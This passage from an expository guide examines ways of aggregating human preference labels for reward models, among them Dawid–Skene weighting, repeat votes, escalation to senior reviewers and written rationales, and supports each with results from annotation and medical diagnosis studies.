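A team that doesn't want to discard pairs can instead give its better labellers more weight, but it's hard to know who they are when nobody has the correct labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this for medical records with a procedure that estimates the labels and the error rates together. A common version starts with the majority label for each item and measures how often each labeller agrees with those labels. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the labellers who agreed more often, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

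For a labeller who is equally accurate whichever answer is right, the ideal weight is $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, where $a$ is their accuracy. A labeller who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% labeller outvotes five 60% labellers but not six. A labeller who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so each of their votes counts as evidence for the other answer.

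Dawid–Skene helps most when some labellers are bad or lean to one side. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of them adversarial, who missed true matches more often than they reported false ones. With three labels per item, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% of the correct labels and majority voting 79.4%. In a version with no adversarial annotators, the lead shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. For preference pairs, the equivalent lopsided error would be a habit of picking the answer on the left. de-Marcos and colleagues prefer simple voting, citing studies in which it beat Dawid–Skene for panels of 10 to 20 fairly good annotators.

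To compare labellers, the standard method also needs them to judge many of the same pairs, which HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 annotators rarely did. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) shows that researchers can estimate labellers' quality even with one label per example, by comparing each labeller's answers with the predictions of a model trained on everyone's labels.

Shared errors are a more serious problem because the method treats agreement as a sign of skill. Suppose three of five labellers have the same misconceptions about mathematics and the other two understand the subject. The three win the first count, so the method rates them as more reliable than the other two. It then gives them more weight in the next round and ends up assigning higher confidence to the wrong labels than a simple count would have.

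Researchers have found this failure in panels of AI models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used Dawid–Skene to estimate an upper limit on how often two models would agree on a false claim, and some pairs exceeded it. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructed a case with three annotators in which a method that assumes independence picks the wrong label with near-certainty, even when it has each annotator's true error rates. It also proved that such a method can keep making errors at a constant rate however many judges vote, even if each judge is better than chance. The mathematics also applies to people, although AI judges that share training data may have more errors in common than human labellers do.

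Their remedy is to estimate how correlated the judges' votes are and give less weight to agreement between judges who usually agree. It outperformed the older methods on three real datasets. Using it with human labellers would require many overlapping judgements, and the method still couldn't detect a mistake that every labeller makes.

### More votes or more pairs?

A second vote on an old pair costs about as much as a first vote on a new one, since the labeller has to read the prompt and both answers either way. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared these two ways to spend a labelling budget on a test set used to find which of two classifiers is more accurate. A classifier here is any program that sorts items into two classes, such as a reward model that picks A or B. Dorner and Hardt proved that with a large enough budget, it is best to collect one label per item.

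The reason is that wrong labels shrink the measured difference between the classifiers. If each label is right with probability $q$, the measured gap in accuracy is only $2q-1$ times the true gap. With labels that are right 70% of the time, a ten-point gap looks like four points. Taking three votes per item raises $q$ to 0.784 and the measured gap to 5.7 points, an increase of 42%. Spending the same money on three times as many items leaves the measured gap at four points but reduces the random error around it, so the gap grows by 73% relative to the error (a factor of the square root of three). Three votes never increase the measured gap by more than 50%, so the larger test set is always better in this comparison. Dorner and Hardt also checked billions of combinations of settings by computer and found no exception.

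Dorner and Hardt's result covers choosing between two reward models but not training one. Even for testing, they make exceptions when a team wants a precise accuracy figure, when unlabelled items are expensive, or when labellers make more mistakes on items that the better classifier gets right. A persuasive falsehood can cause the last problem by fooling both the labellers and the weaker reward model, so that the test favours the weaker model. Repeat votes can then help, but only if most labellers recognise the falsehood. Dorner and Hardt also recommend collecting several labels per item on a small sample to find ambiguities in the task before labelling at scale.

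The evidence on training is mixed. Dorner and Hardt cite earlier work in which repeat labels were better for some decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, when the labels were very noisy. In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) studied language tasks. They spent most of the budget on single labels, trained a model on them, and used the remainder to relabel the examples that the model flagged as probable errors. On four tasks, this matched or beat collecting several labels for every example, and it seems a sensible compromise for preference data too.

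A team that has paid for several votes per pair wastes some of that money if it reduces them to one label. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) proves that, under its assumptions, a model trained on majority labels learns less efficiently than one trained on every vote, and that the disadvantage grows with the square root of the number of votes.

Adding new pairs doesn't always improve a reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) added 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set, and performance barely changed. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 290,000 carefully curated pairs, beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion. The curation combined human checking of fewer than 500,000 pairs with automatic filtering of the rest, so the experiment shows that quality matters but not whether a second human vote is the best way to improve it.

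## How does escalation to a senior reviewer work?

Extra votes can't correct a mistake that most labellers make, but a reviewer who knows more than they do might. Settling an escalated pair by a reasoned decision is called adjudication.

Researchers report majority votes more often than adjudication. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to extract details of 1,901 human labelling tasks from language technology papers published between 2022 and 2025. The papers reported a majority vote for 12.0% of the tasks, discussion for 5.5%, and a decision by an expert for 2.2% and by a third annotator for 1.4%. They described no way of settling disagreements for 75.6% of the tasks, although some of those probably had only one annotator per item.

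### Arbitration, discussion and panels

In arbitration, one senior person settles the disagreement. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) tests AI systems on questions about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. Two annotators answered each question independently, and a senior haematologist decided every question that they disagreed on or that only one of them had answered. The haematologist worked from the same records, with the same cut-off date, and could decline to answer, in which case the researchers dropped the question.

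The original labellers can also settle a disagreement themselves. For *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for AI advice, two of the authors each scored all 4,134 responses. If their scores differed by two points or more, both reread the notes on the scenario, exchanged scores and written justifications, and agreed on a final score, which could be one that neither had given at first. Labellers who must pick A or B can't compromise this way unless the team allows ties.

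A panel can discuss a disagreement first and send it to a senior reviewer only if it persists. In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2018) tested an AI system that screens photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. Two retinal specialists graded each disputed image separately, then took turns revising their grades after seeing the other's grade and comments. If they still disagreed after grading the image three times each, a separate senior specialist decided. One image could therefore take seven expert gradings, which may be worthwhile for a medical reference standard but would be hard to justify for a routine comparison of two AI answers.

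Versions of the same sequence that take less work are common. In the first two stages of *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, two annotators discussed their disagreements and a senior researcher in learning sciences decided the ones they couldn't resolve. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of comments on the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh, reversed the order. One senior validator reviewed each disagreement and passed only the difficult ones to a small panel.

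### The CheemsBench pipeline

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *CHEEMS*, describe a full escalation process for preference data. They built CheemsBench, a Chinese-language benchmark for reward models, with about 2,500 prompts and five answers to each. A team of 29 professional labellers compared the answers three at a time. The process had already been in use for more than six months on other preference data, and it works as follows:

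1. Two labellers judge the same answers without seeing each other's choices, and must reach 90% agreement.
2. Where they differ, they discuss the answers and try to agree on what the labelling guidelines require, not on what they personally prefer.
3. If they can't resolve a significant disagreement, it goes to the data delivery team, then to the data operations team and finally to the algorithm developers.
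4. The delivery team checks 30% of the labels, the operations team makes its own 30% check, and the research team validates the final results.
5. The teams regularly plant examples with known answers among the labels under review, which tests the reviewers as well as the labellers.

The 90% requirement is far above the 63% to 77% agreement in OpenAI's and Anthropic's early papers. It is a target, not a measured result, and it is unclear from the paper whether labellers have to meet it before or after they talk. Two people working alone would struggle to reach 90% agreement on open-ended prompts, so meeting the target probably depends heavily on the discussions.

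Labellers can settle a disagreement more easily when they discuss it in terms of the guidelines, because two labellers with different tastes can still agree that a rule favours the shorter answer. If no rule covers the case, the pair of answers goes to people who can say what the rule should be. At the highest level, those people are the developers, so the labels for the hardest cases may reflect what the developers want more than what the labellers like.

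If the two teams each check a random 30% of the whole dataset, 49% of the labels (0.7 × 0.7) get neither check.

Wen and colleagues call these checks single-blind, apparently because the reviewers can see the label they are checking. They chose this approach because they had few experienced reviewers and wanted them to cover as many labels as possible. Checking a visible label is quicker than judging the answers afresh, but it makes it easier for reviewers to agree without thinking. The planted examples help catch reviewers who do that. A later stage can also reject a label that an earlier one approved, which gives reviewers another reason to check carefully.

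Even this process left contradictions. Different labellers compared overlapping sets of three answers, so the combined results could rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Escalation can't catch such a loop if each comparison looks reasonable. The researchers used an algorithm to find the loops and treat the answers in them as equally good. They report that the original judgements conflicted with the resulting rankings 20% of the time for prompts from public datasets and 22% of the time for instructions from real users.

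### When discussion fails

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can pick the best of several long research reports written by AI. AI judges first scored the reports against detailed criteria. Three annotators, each with a PhD or studying for one, then ranked each set of reports independently and discussed any differences. Agreement rose from 63% to about 85% after discussion. The researchers removed items the annotators still couldn't agree on, reasoning that each report might have its own strengths and none be the clear winner.

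The 63% agreement is better than it looks, because about half of the final items contain three or four reports, and even three reports can be ranked in six ways. The rise to 85% doesn't measure how much more accurate the rankings became. Someone who missed a fabricated citation will usually change their ranking when a colleague points it out, which improves the label. But people also give way because a colleague is more confident or because they want to finish, and that raises agreement too.

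Discarding the remainder makes sense for a benchmark, since it's unfair to mark a model wrong on a question with no right answer. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers preferences about images, video and audio as well as text, likewise removed 15% of its samples because annotators reached no consensus. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) asked a third native speaker to reconcile conflicting labels and, if that failed, replaced the sample with a new one. Replacement keeps the dataset at its planned size but still swaps hard cases for easier ones.

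### Which disagreements go up

The simplest rule is to escalate every disagreement, as the myeloma study did. If labellers record how strongly they prefer one response, a team can escalate only the large disagreements. *OMIBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad problems with several images, sent an item to a senior reviewer if two ratings differed by at least two points or if one person marked a solution valid and the other invalid.

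A rule that escalates a pair when two labels differ by at least two points has different effects on different preference scales. On a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, it escalates every pair on which two labellers preferred opposite answers, as well as those where one chose a tie and the other chose "A much better". On a four-point scale with no tie, it doesn't escalate a pair when one labeller chose "A slightly better" and the other chose "B slightly better". This may be a sensible way to save reviewers' time, since those are the disagreements most likely to change if the same labellers look again.

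The Thai eye study chose which disagreements to escalate based on their consequences. It sent an image to the panel when a local grader and the AI system disagreed and at least one of them graded it as moderate disease or worse. It did not escalate disagreements between no disease and mild disease, because neither diagnosis would lead to a referral. A team labelling preference pairs could similarly escalate disputes about false or dangerous content and leave disputes about headings to a vote.

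In its last stage, SafeTutors used a majority vote among three workers and escalated only the items on which all three chose different labels, 4.2% of the total. Under this rule, a forced choice between A and B would never be escalated, because at least two of the three workers would always agree.

### What the reviewer sees

In OMIBench, the senior reviewer read the full annotation history before deciding whether to keep the original work, accept the second person's revision or rewrite it. Reading the history saves time and shows the reviewer any useful reasons the labellers wrote down. But a reviewer who already knows the votes no longer provides an independent judgement.

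*From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) asked AI agents to turn engineering briefs into specifications. One author ruled on 41 disputed specifications. The other then judged them again in shuffled order, without seeing the first author's verdicts or comments, or which AI provider had produced each specification. Hiding the earlier verdicts was necessary to measure how often the two authors agreed independently, which they did on 33 of the 41 specifications (a kappa of 0.60).

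A reviewer can also judge first and read the comments afterwards. Cecil and Freedman (2026) used this order in *Beyond Majority Vote* to check chatbots' medical answers for factual errors. Medical experts gave an initial verdict on a section of text, read what the earlier annotators and an AI judge had said about it, and then revised their own verdict. Some experts who had seen no error at first found one after reading the comments. Cecil and Freedman warn that a persuasive but mistaken comment could have the same effect. Keeping both verdicts at least shows which decisions the comments changed.

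Under this approach, reviewers may cling to their first verdict. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), a randomised experiment with reviewers of scientific papers, found no evidence of this. But the experiment left out the social pressures of a real conference, and a senior reviewer may feel similar pressures when changing a verdict in front of junior colleagues.

### Appeals and spot checks

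A labeller who is overruled usually cannot appeal. OMIBench makes the senior reviewer's decision binding, and *When Empathy Misses the Goal* treats the agreed score as final. In CheemsBench, later stages can overturn earlier ones, but Wen and colleagues describe no way for a labeller to challenge the reviewer's decision.

One reason to allow appeals is that reviewers also disagree with one another. In the engineering study, the verdict on eight of the 41 specifications depended on which author gave it. Cecil and Freedman had two medical experts review some of the same sections, and they disagreed on 19% of them. Fact checkers, who looked for published evidence, disagreed on 33%. A team could limit appeals by requiring the labeller to point to a factual error or a guideline that the reviewer overlooked.

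Pairs on which labellers agree need checking too, since two labellers can make the same mistake. In the myeloma study, an answer that both annotators gave became the reference answer without further review. OMIBench drew a random 5% of its examples each week, spread across problem types and difficulty levels, and had senior reviewers judge them without knowing who had done the original work. The Thai study had its specialists grade 5% of the images on which the local grader and the AI system agreed. Checking a 5% sample can show how often agreed labels are wrong, but it finds only about one in twenty of the errors.

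Cecil and Freedman searched for shared mistakes more systematically. Their human annotators disagreed on 402 sections. An AI judge flagged another 389 in which no annotator had marked an error, so human disagreement alone would not have sent them to a reviewer. The medical experts confirmed about 90% of the errors the AI judge reported, although they had read its comments before giving their final verdict.

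### Escalation or five votes?

The jury arithmetic for majority votes also shows what escalation can achieve. Suppose again that every labeller is right 70% of the time and that their errors are independent. Two labellers agree on the right answer for 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7) and on the wrong one for 9% (0.3 × 0.3). They disagree on the other 42%, which go to a reviewer. If the reviewer is right on a share $r$ of those, the accuracy of the final labels is

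$$0.49 + 0.42r$$

Even a perfect reviewer raises accuracy only to 91%, because the 9% of pairs that both labellers got wrong are never escalated. A reviewer who is only as accurate as the labellers gives 78.4%, the same as a majority of three, because the reviewer is then a third voter. To match the 83.7% accuracy of five votes, the reviewer must be right on 82.6% of the pairs on which the labellers disagree.

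That is a demanding standard. Two reviewers who met it and made independent errors would agree with each other about 71% of the time. The experts who judged AI-written research reports in the February 2026 study agreed almost exactly that often, but they judged all the pairs, including the easy ones.

If a review costs as much as five labels, escalation costs 2 + 0.42 × 5, or 4.1 labels per pair. A five-vote majority can stop as soon as three labellers agree. It needs three votes on 37% of pairs and four on another 37%, for an average of 3.9 labels per pair. The two methods cost the same when a review costs as much as about 4.5 labels.

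A label takes four or five minutes in projects that publish their timings. The CheemsBench labellers completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, which is 12 minutes per comparison, or four minutes for each of its three pairs. For *DramaGrow* (2026), a benchmark on serial drama, annotators made 480 pair judgements in 39.9 hours, or about five minutes each, including the time to give a reason and quote evidence. At five minutes per label, a review that costs as much as five labels pays for 25 minutes of a labeller's time, or about 12 minutes from a reviewer who earns twice as much. A ten-minute discussion between two labellers costs about as much as four labels.

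The assumption that every pair is equally hard matters most. Contested pairs are harder than average because easy pairs rarely divide people, as OpenAI found with its summaries. The second column below keeps the labellers' average accuracy at 70%, but makes them right 90% of the time on half the pairs and 50% of the time on the other half.

| | All pairs equally hard | Half easy, half coin tosses |
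|---|---|---|
| Pairs that reach the reviewer | 42% | 34% |
| Pairs on which both labellers are wrong | 9% | 13% |
| Accuracy with a perfect reviewer | 91% | 87% |
| Accuracy of a five-vote majority | 83.7% | 74.6% |
| An ordinary labeller's accuracy on contested pairs | 70% | 61% |
| Reviewer accuracy needed to match five votes | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| Cost of escalation, in labels per pair | 4.1 | 3.7 |
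| Cost of five votes with early stopping | 3.9 | 3.7 |

When contested pairs are harder, the accuracy a reviewer needs to match five votes falls from 82.6% to 63.4%, because labellers can only guess on almost three quarters of those pairs, and extra votes don't improve guesses. But the reviewer's job is also harder. A reviewer who got all the easy pairs right and guessed on the rest would score 63.2%, slightly below five votes.

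In this example, escalation therefore beats voting only if the reviewer can see something in the hard pairs that the labellers can't. A mathematician can do so when the labellers disagree about the Sieve of Eratosthenes. The calculation doesn't apply when they disagree about how long an answer about necklaces should be, because it assumes that one of the two answers is right.

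## What do written reasons add?

A rationale is a labeller's or reviewer's written reason for a label. A senior reviewer can use it to see what to check. It can also expose a careless label, because a labeller who didn't read the answers will struggle to write a reason that fits them. Other people can apply the reason to similar pairs, build it into the guidelines or argue against it, which they can't do with a vote alone.

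Here is an invented example. A user asks for three vegetarian dinners that take less than 30 minutes. Answer A sets out three recipes under neat headings, but one is a lentil bake that needs 40 minutes in the oven. Answer B describes three quick dishes in one plain paragraph. The first labeller chooses A and writes:

> A is better.

The second labeller chooses B and writes:

> B is better. The guidelines rank instruction-following above formatting. A's lentil bake needs 40 minutes in the oven, while B's dishes all take under 25. If the bake fitted the time limit, I would choose A for its layout.

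The first reason only repeats the vote. With the second, a reviewer can check the oven time in seconds, and the first labeller can admit to having missed it. Its last sentence also shows that the second labeller likes A's layout too, so the dispute is about a fact and not about taste. The rule in the example comes from HelpSteer2-Preference, for which Wang and colleagues told annotators to put following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity.

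### Telling errors from real differences

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used written reasons to separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false or left the question open. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, which produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, each annotator judged whether every explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who had written it. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it now rejected their own explanation.

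One item paired a statement that the Jesuits had made little effort to convert people in Asia with a claim that the Jesuits helped to convert them. An annotator marked the first as supporting the second, but the explanation was about a speaker who didn't understand, and neither sentence mentions a speaker. All four annotators rejected the explanation, including the one who wrote it.

The annotators withdrew 11% of their explanations, so 129 of the 878 distinct labels were counted as errors. Removing the withdrawn explanations raised agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only the explanations that most colleagues accepted raised it to 0.69, though a rule that removes whatever colleagues reject will tend to increase agreement anyway. After the annotators had withdrawn their errors, the average item still had 1.5 valid labels, which means that much of the disagreement did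 not come from error.

Reading the reasons was only slightly better at finding errors than counting votes. The researchers ranked the labels in several ways, with the most suspicious first, and counted the errors among the top 100:

| How the labels were ranked | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| At random | 15 |
| Fewest votes from 100 crowdworkers | 35 |
| Fewest votes from the four annotators | 42 |
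| Lowest ratings of the explanations by GPT-4 | 46 |
| Fewest colleagues accepting the explanations | 47 |

The last method found five more errors than counting the annotators' own votes did. It took each annotator about 15 hours, on top of the 26 hours they had spent on labels and explanations.

"Error" is also a strong word for a withdrawn explanation, because the annotator may have changed their mind after reading a colleague's argument or may never have had a settled view. Both seem more likely with preferences than with logic. The procedure could still work for preference pairs, though Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested it only on sentence pairs. If the labellers who chose A later withdraw their reasons and those who chose B do not, A was probably a mistake. If both sides stand by their reasons, the disagreement is probably real.

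### Arguing over hard questions

Reasons can also change labels directly if labellers read one another's. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) asked crowdworkers whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a certain place. The official rules were not obvious. For example, workers could assume that a national official had lived in the country they served, but not that someone had lived in the city where they worked. Workers answered, wrote a reason, read another worker's reason for the opposite answer and could then switch answers.

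Workers who explained their answers and then saw a counter-argument were 71% accurate, compared with 59% for workers who only answered. The workers who gave explanations were already 66% accurate before they saw any counter-argument. Having to explain a choice may make people choose more carefully, although the researchers couldn't rule out that the two groups differed in ability.

The full system used only workers who wrote relatively complex reasons, and asked for arguments only where needed. It reached 84% accuracy, compared with 58% for a majority vote and 64% for a weighted vote of the Dawid–Skene type on the same budget. Extra votes stopped helping after three or four workers, because most workers were wrong about the same sentences. A good argument from one labeller can help most in such cases.

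But the researchers had picked 20 very difficult sentences, and the correct answer to all of them was yes. Anything that made workers more likely to say yes would have raised their scores, even if they hadn't understood the argument.

A follow-up study, *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018), replaced the single counter-argument with a live text chat between two workers who disagreed. On nearly the same sentences, chatting raised workers' accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, while reading one counter-argument raised it by 6.8. On word-association puzzles with about seven to ten possible answers, the accuracy of 12 workers rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. The puzzles were ideal for argument because the researchers had checked with expert testers that each had one best answer.

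Chen and colleagues also rewrote the instructions as five short, named rules after noticing in trials that arguments that cited the guidelines were more convincing. Workers used the names in 70% of discussions. But citing a rule didn't make a pair of workers more likely to agree, so the names may have helped mainly by making arguments quicker to write and check.

### Disagreements that discussion can't settle

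Some disputes have no right answer that discussion could reveal. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) compared a fairly objective task with a subjective one. Some crowdworkers judged what sentences implied about where people had lived or died, and others judged whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic. Groups of two or three who disagreed discussed each case by text. Each member then voted privately for one of the two labels or for "irresolvable".

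Discussion made workers more accurate on the 25 sentences with known answers. Two smaller groups of workers reconsidered their labels without discussion, and one of them also learned how other people had voted. Neither group improved detectably. This suggests the benefit came from exchanging reasons rather than from a second look or from knowing that others disagreed.

Groups were less likely to reach agreement when their members blamed the dispute on personal taste, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of settling a case were about a ninth as high if every member called it a matter of taste as if nobody did. Workers gave their final view of the cause after the discussion, so part of this link may arise because those who had failed to agree then called the case subjective. The type of task was a poorer predictor, as groups settled disputes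 over sarcasm about as readily as disputes over where people had lived.

A team labelling preference pairs could therefore read the reasons before deciding what to do with a pair. If one labeller says that an answer contains a false date, someone should check the date. If one prefers a short answer and the other a detailed one, and no guideline covers length, a longer discussion will probably produce agreement only because one of them gives in.

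### Training a reward model on reasons

HelpSteer2-Preference was, as far as its creators knew, the first openly released general-purpose preference dataset to include human-written reasons. Annotators scored both answers, chose one and explained the choice in a text box. They had little guidance on the explanation beyond what to call the two answers. The explanations averaged about four sentences, and 98% mentioned both answers.

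In about 8% of the justifications, annotators never said which answer was better. Some wrote that the two were equally good, a judgement they couldn't record on the form because they had to choose one. Wang and colleagues left these justifications out because they wanted a uniform format for training.

Wang and colleagues also asked an AI model what the justifications discussed. It found helpfulness in 78%, correctness in 61%, length in 24% and tone, such as friendliness, in 6%. They see the low figure for tone as a sign that their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance. But tone may have influenced annotators who didn't mention it because they knew from the guidelines which reasons would look respectable.

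To find out whether reasons improve training, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to write a justification and then name the better answer. They trained another copy only to name the better answer. The table shows the scores on RewardBench, a public test of reward models:

| Part of the test | Justification and verdict | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 94.4 | 96.1 |
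| Difficult chat comparisons | 82.2 | 80.0 |
| Safety | 90.9 | 93.1 |
| Mathematics and code | 84.9 | 90.9 |
| Average | 88.1 | 90.0 |

The justifications lowered the average score, and mathematics and code account for over three quarters of the gap. This is unsurprising because HelpSteer2 had filtered out prompts containing code. On difficult chat comparisons, which Wang and colleagues consider closest to their data, the model that wrote justifications scored slightly higher. A difference of two points could easily be chance, because the researchers reported the best result from several training settings.

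Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can work out why one answer is better more effectively on its own than by copying human explanations. They add that they had only about 6,600 pairs, that the reasons had no fixed form, and that more structured reasons might give a different result. Both versions scored well below their best conventional reward model, which reached 94.1. On this evidence, the better argument for collecting reasons is that they help people check labels.

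### Reasons made up after the choice

People can explain choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 online workers compared AI-written texts, and the researchers secretly swapped the chosen text for the rejected one four times per person. Thirty-nine workers noticed none of the swaps. Some then gave reasons that fitted the text they had rejected, while others described the text they had chosen or wrote only vague praise.

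*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a reanalysis of the VariErr data, treats explanations written during labelling as a record of the annotators' reasoning at the time. The swaps suggest that even these explanations may be unreliable, since people can invent a reason within moments and believe it.

An invented reason may still be a good one. A reviewer can use the fact that the lentil bake takes 40 minutes, whether or not the oven time decided the second labeller's vote. Invented reasons are a more serious problem when a team uses reasons to judge whether a labeller was careful or to find out what people really want.

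One safeguard is to check whether the reason matches the label. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a preference dataset about how AI agents handle personal information, uses an AI judge to assess which answer each explanation supports and whether it contradicts the boxes the labeller ticked. In the swap experiment, this check could have caught workers whose reasons described their original choice, but not those who defended the swapped one. VariErr's delayed second look is a stronger test because annotators have had time to forget what they wrote.

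The length of a written reason is a poor measure of how carefully an annotator worked. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) describes one VariErr annotator who typically wrote detailed explanations and another who often wrote just "irrelevant" or "paraphrases". These were stable differences in style, so a manager who rejected short reasons would have penalised the second annotator for writing tersely.

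### Persuasion, rank and time

In early trials of MicroTalk, almost as many workers gave up a correct answer because of a bad argument as gave up a wrong answer because of a good one. Workers changed their answers 46% of the time when they read better-written counter-arguments from the researchers, compared with 20% for arguments by other workers, but the changes were no more likely to be in the right direction. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that rationales written by language models also shift people's ratings of how plausible an answer is. PrivacyAlign guards against this by hiding its AI analysis until the labeller has submitted both a preference and an explanation.

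Drapeau and colleagues tried selecting workers who were harder to fool. They scored workers' own reasons with a readability formula, which estimates the school grade needed to understand a text. Workers who scored above the median were right 78% of the time after reading counter-arguments, against 71% for all workers. But Chen and colleagues found that the same filter had little effect in their trials and removed many workers. They switched to training workers, who picked the best justification from a list and learned what was wrong with the others. Training seems more promising, although the experiment didn't separate its effect from that of the chat.

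A group can do well even when one member dominates the discussion. Schaekermann and colleagues found that groups settled more cases, and settled them correctly more often, when some members wrote much more than others. Perhaps the person who had spotted the answer had more to say.

People can also give way to someone of higher rank. VariErr's annotators were master's students and the paper's first author, so removing names from the explanations kept the students from being told which ones came from the person running the project. With only four annotators, though, a distinctive style could still identify the writer. Schaekermann and colleagues gave workers pseudonyms and kept their final votes private. Groups that began split two to one adopted the majority's original answer about half the time. The researchers take this as evidence against groupthink, but the other cases include groups that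 never agreed, so the result doesn't show how often a lone dissenter won. None of these groups included a senior reviewer who could overrule them.

Collecting written reasons also takes longer. Workers took a median of 25 minutes to label 20 sentences with MicroTalk and 15 minutes without it. A Cicero discussion took 225 seconds of worker time on average, including waiting, while reading and answering a single counter-argument took 14 seconds. Chen and colleagues recommend saving discussion for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions, because a larger number of noisier labels may be better value for training.

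Limiting their length makes written reasons cheaper to collect. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later dataset in the HelpSteer series, asked labellers for only one or two sentences, and the average justification fell from 483 characters to 215. A labeller can name a guideline and point to the evidence in that space, but can also write just "B is clearer and more accurate", which gives a reviewer nothing to check.

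A team could save more time by asking for reasons only when labellers disagree, but the first labeller would then have to reconstruct the reason for an earlier choice and might make one up, as happened in the swap experiment. A sensible compromise is to ask every labeller to write one sentence straight away naming the detail that decided the choice, and to ask for a fuller reason only if labellers disagree.

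## Do senior reviewers give better labels than a vote?

A fair comparison of voting and senior review needs a correct answer that came from neither of them, and preference data rarely has one. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for reward models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Whenever three annotators disagreed about a run, two senior reviewers examined it together, and their decision became the official label. If those labels were used to compare the two methods, the senior reviewers would be right about every disputed run by definition.

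Some labels can be checked against an answer that doesn't come from the annotators. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) uses problems whose solutions a computer can check, for example by running the code, and assumes that experts would always prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), which has questions about very long videos, the benchmark's creators already had an intended winner for each pair. The majority of three annotators chose it on 147 of 152 pairs. All three agreed on 126 pairs, so the vote was right on at least 21 of the 26 where they disagreed, and a senior reviewer could have corrected at most five labels. But software helped these annotators by finding the relevant moments in the videos and underlining the differences between the two answers.

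For most preference pairs, a computer can't check which response is better, and neither response was designed to be the better one. Much of the evidence therefore comes from medicine, where researchers can sometimes find out what was wrong with the patient.

### Tests with a known diagnosis

*Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) reused the diagnoses that 290 British family doctors had made independently in two earlier experiments. Each fictitious patient had one correct diagnosis. The study simulated thousands of groups of three to nine doctors. The most common diagnosis in a group was right more often than the average doctor, and larger groups did better. Taking the diagnosis of the group's most experienced doctor generally lowered accuracy. Doctors with more years in practice were slightly less accurate,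 though that difference could be due to chance.

Specialists don't necessarily do better than a group either. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) looked at 166 teaching cases that specialists had tried to solve in their own field. The specialists were right 66.3% of the time. Two people from other fields who pooled their answers were right 77.7% of the time, and nine were right 85.5% of the time. Scoring may explain part of the gap, because an answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the top three, and a pooled list was more likely to fill all three places. The specialists also had little advantage over individuals from other fields, who were right 63.9% of the time.

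Both studies are good evidence against assuming that a senior person is more accurate. Neither tested adjudication, in which a senior doctor looks at a disputed case, reads the others' reasons and decides. In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (2018), pooled readings of spine X-rays were more accurate than even the best reader's when the readers were about equally skilled, but the best reader did better alone when their skill differed widely. A team should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy, perhaps on pairs with checkable answers, before letting them make the final decision.

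Breast screening offers a test of real review. In Britain two people read each scan, and further readers arbitrate if they disagree. Some centres also review every case that both readers want to call back for more tests. For *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), pairs of readers arbitrated afresh the cases of women screened at two London centres. The researchers then compared the decisions with the cancers that doctors found over 39 months. These are the results for the part of the study without AI:

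| Rule for calling a woman back | Women with cancer called back | Women without cancer left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Either reader wants to | 55.7% | 91.3% |
| Arbitrators decide | 48.0% | 96.5% |

Arbitration spared roughly 2,300 healthy women an unnecessary recall, but it also cancelled the recall of about 56 women who had cancer or later developed it. Some of those cancers may have been invisible at the time, but the original screening had found 26 of them. The trade may well be worthwhile. However, reviewers sometimes overrule people who were right, and researchers can't detect these errors if they treat the reviewers' verdict as the truth.

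### Three specialists before and after discussion

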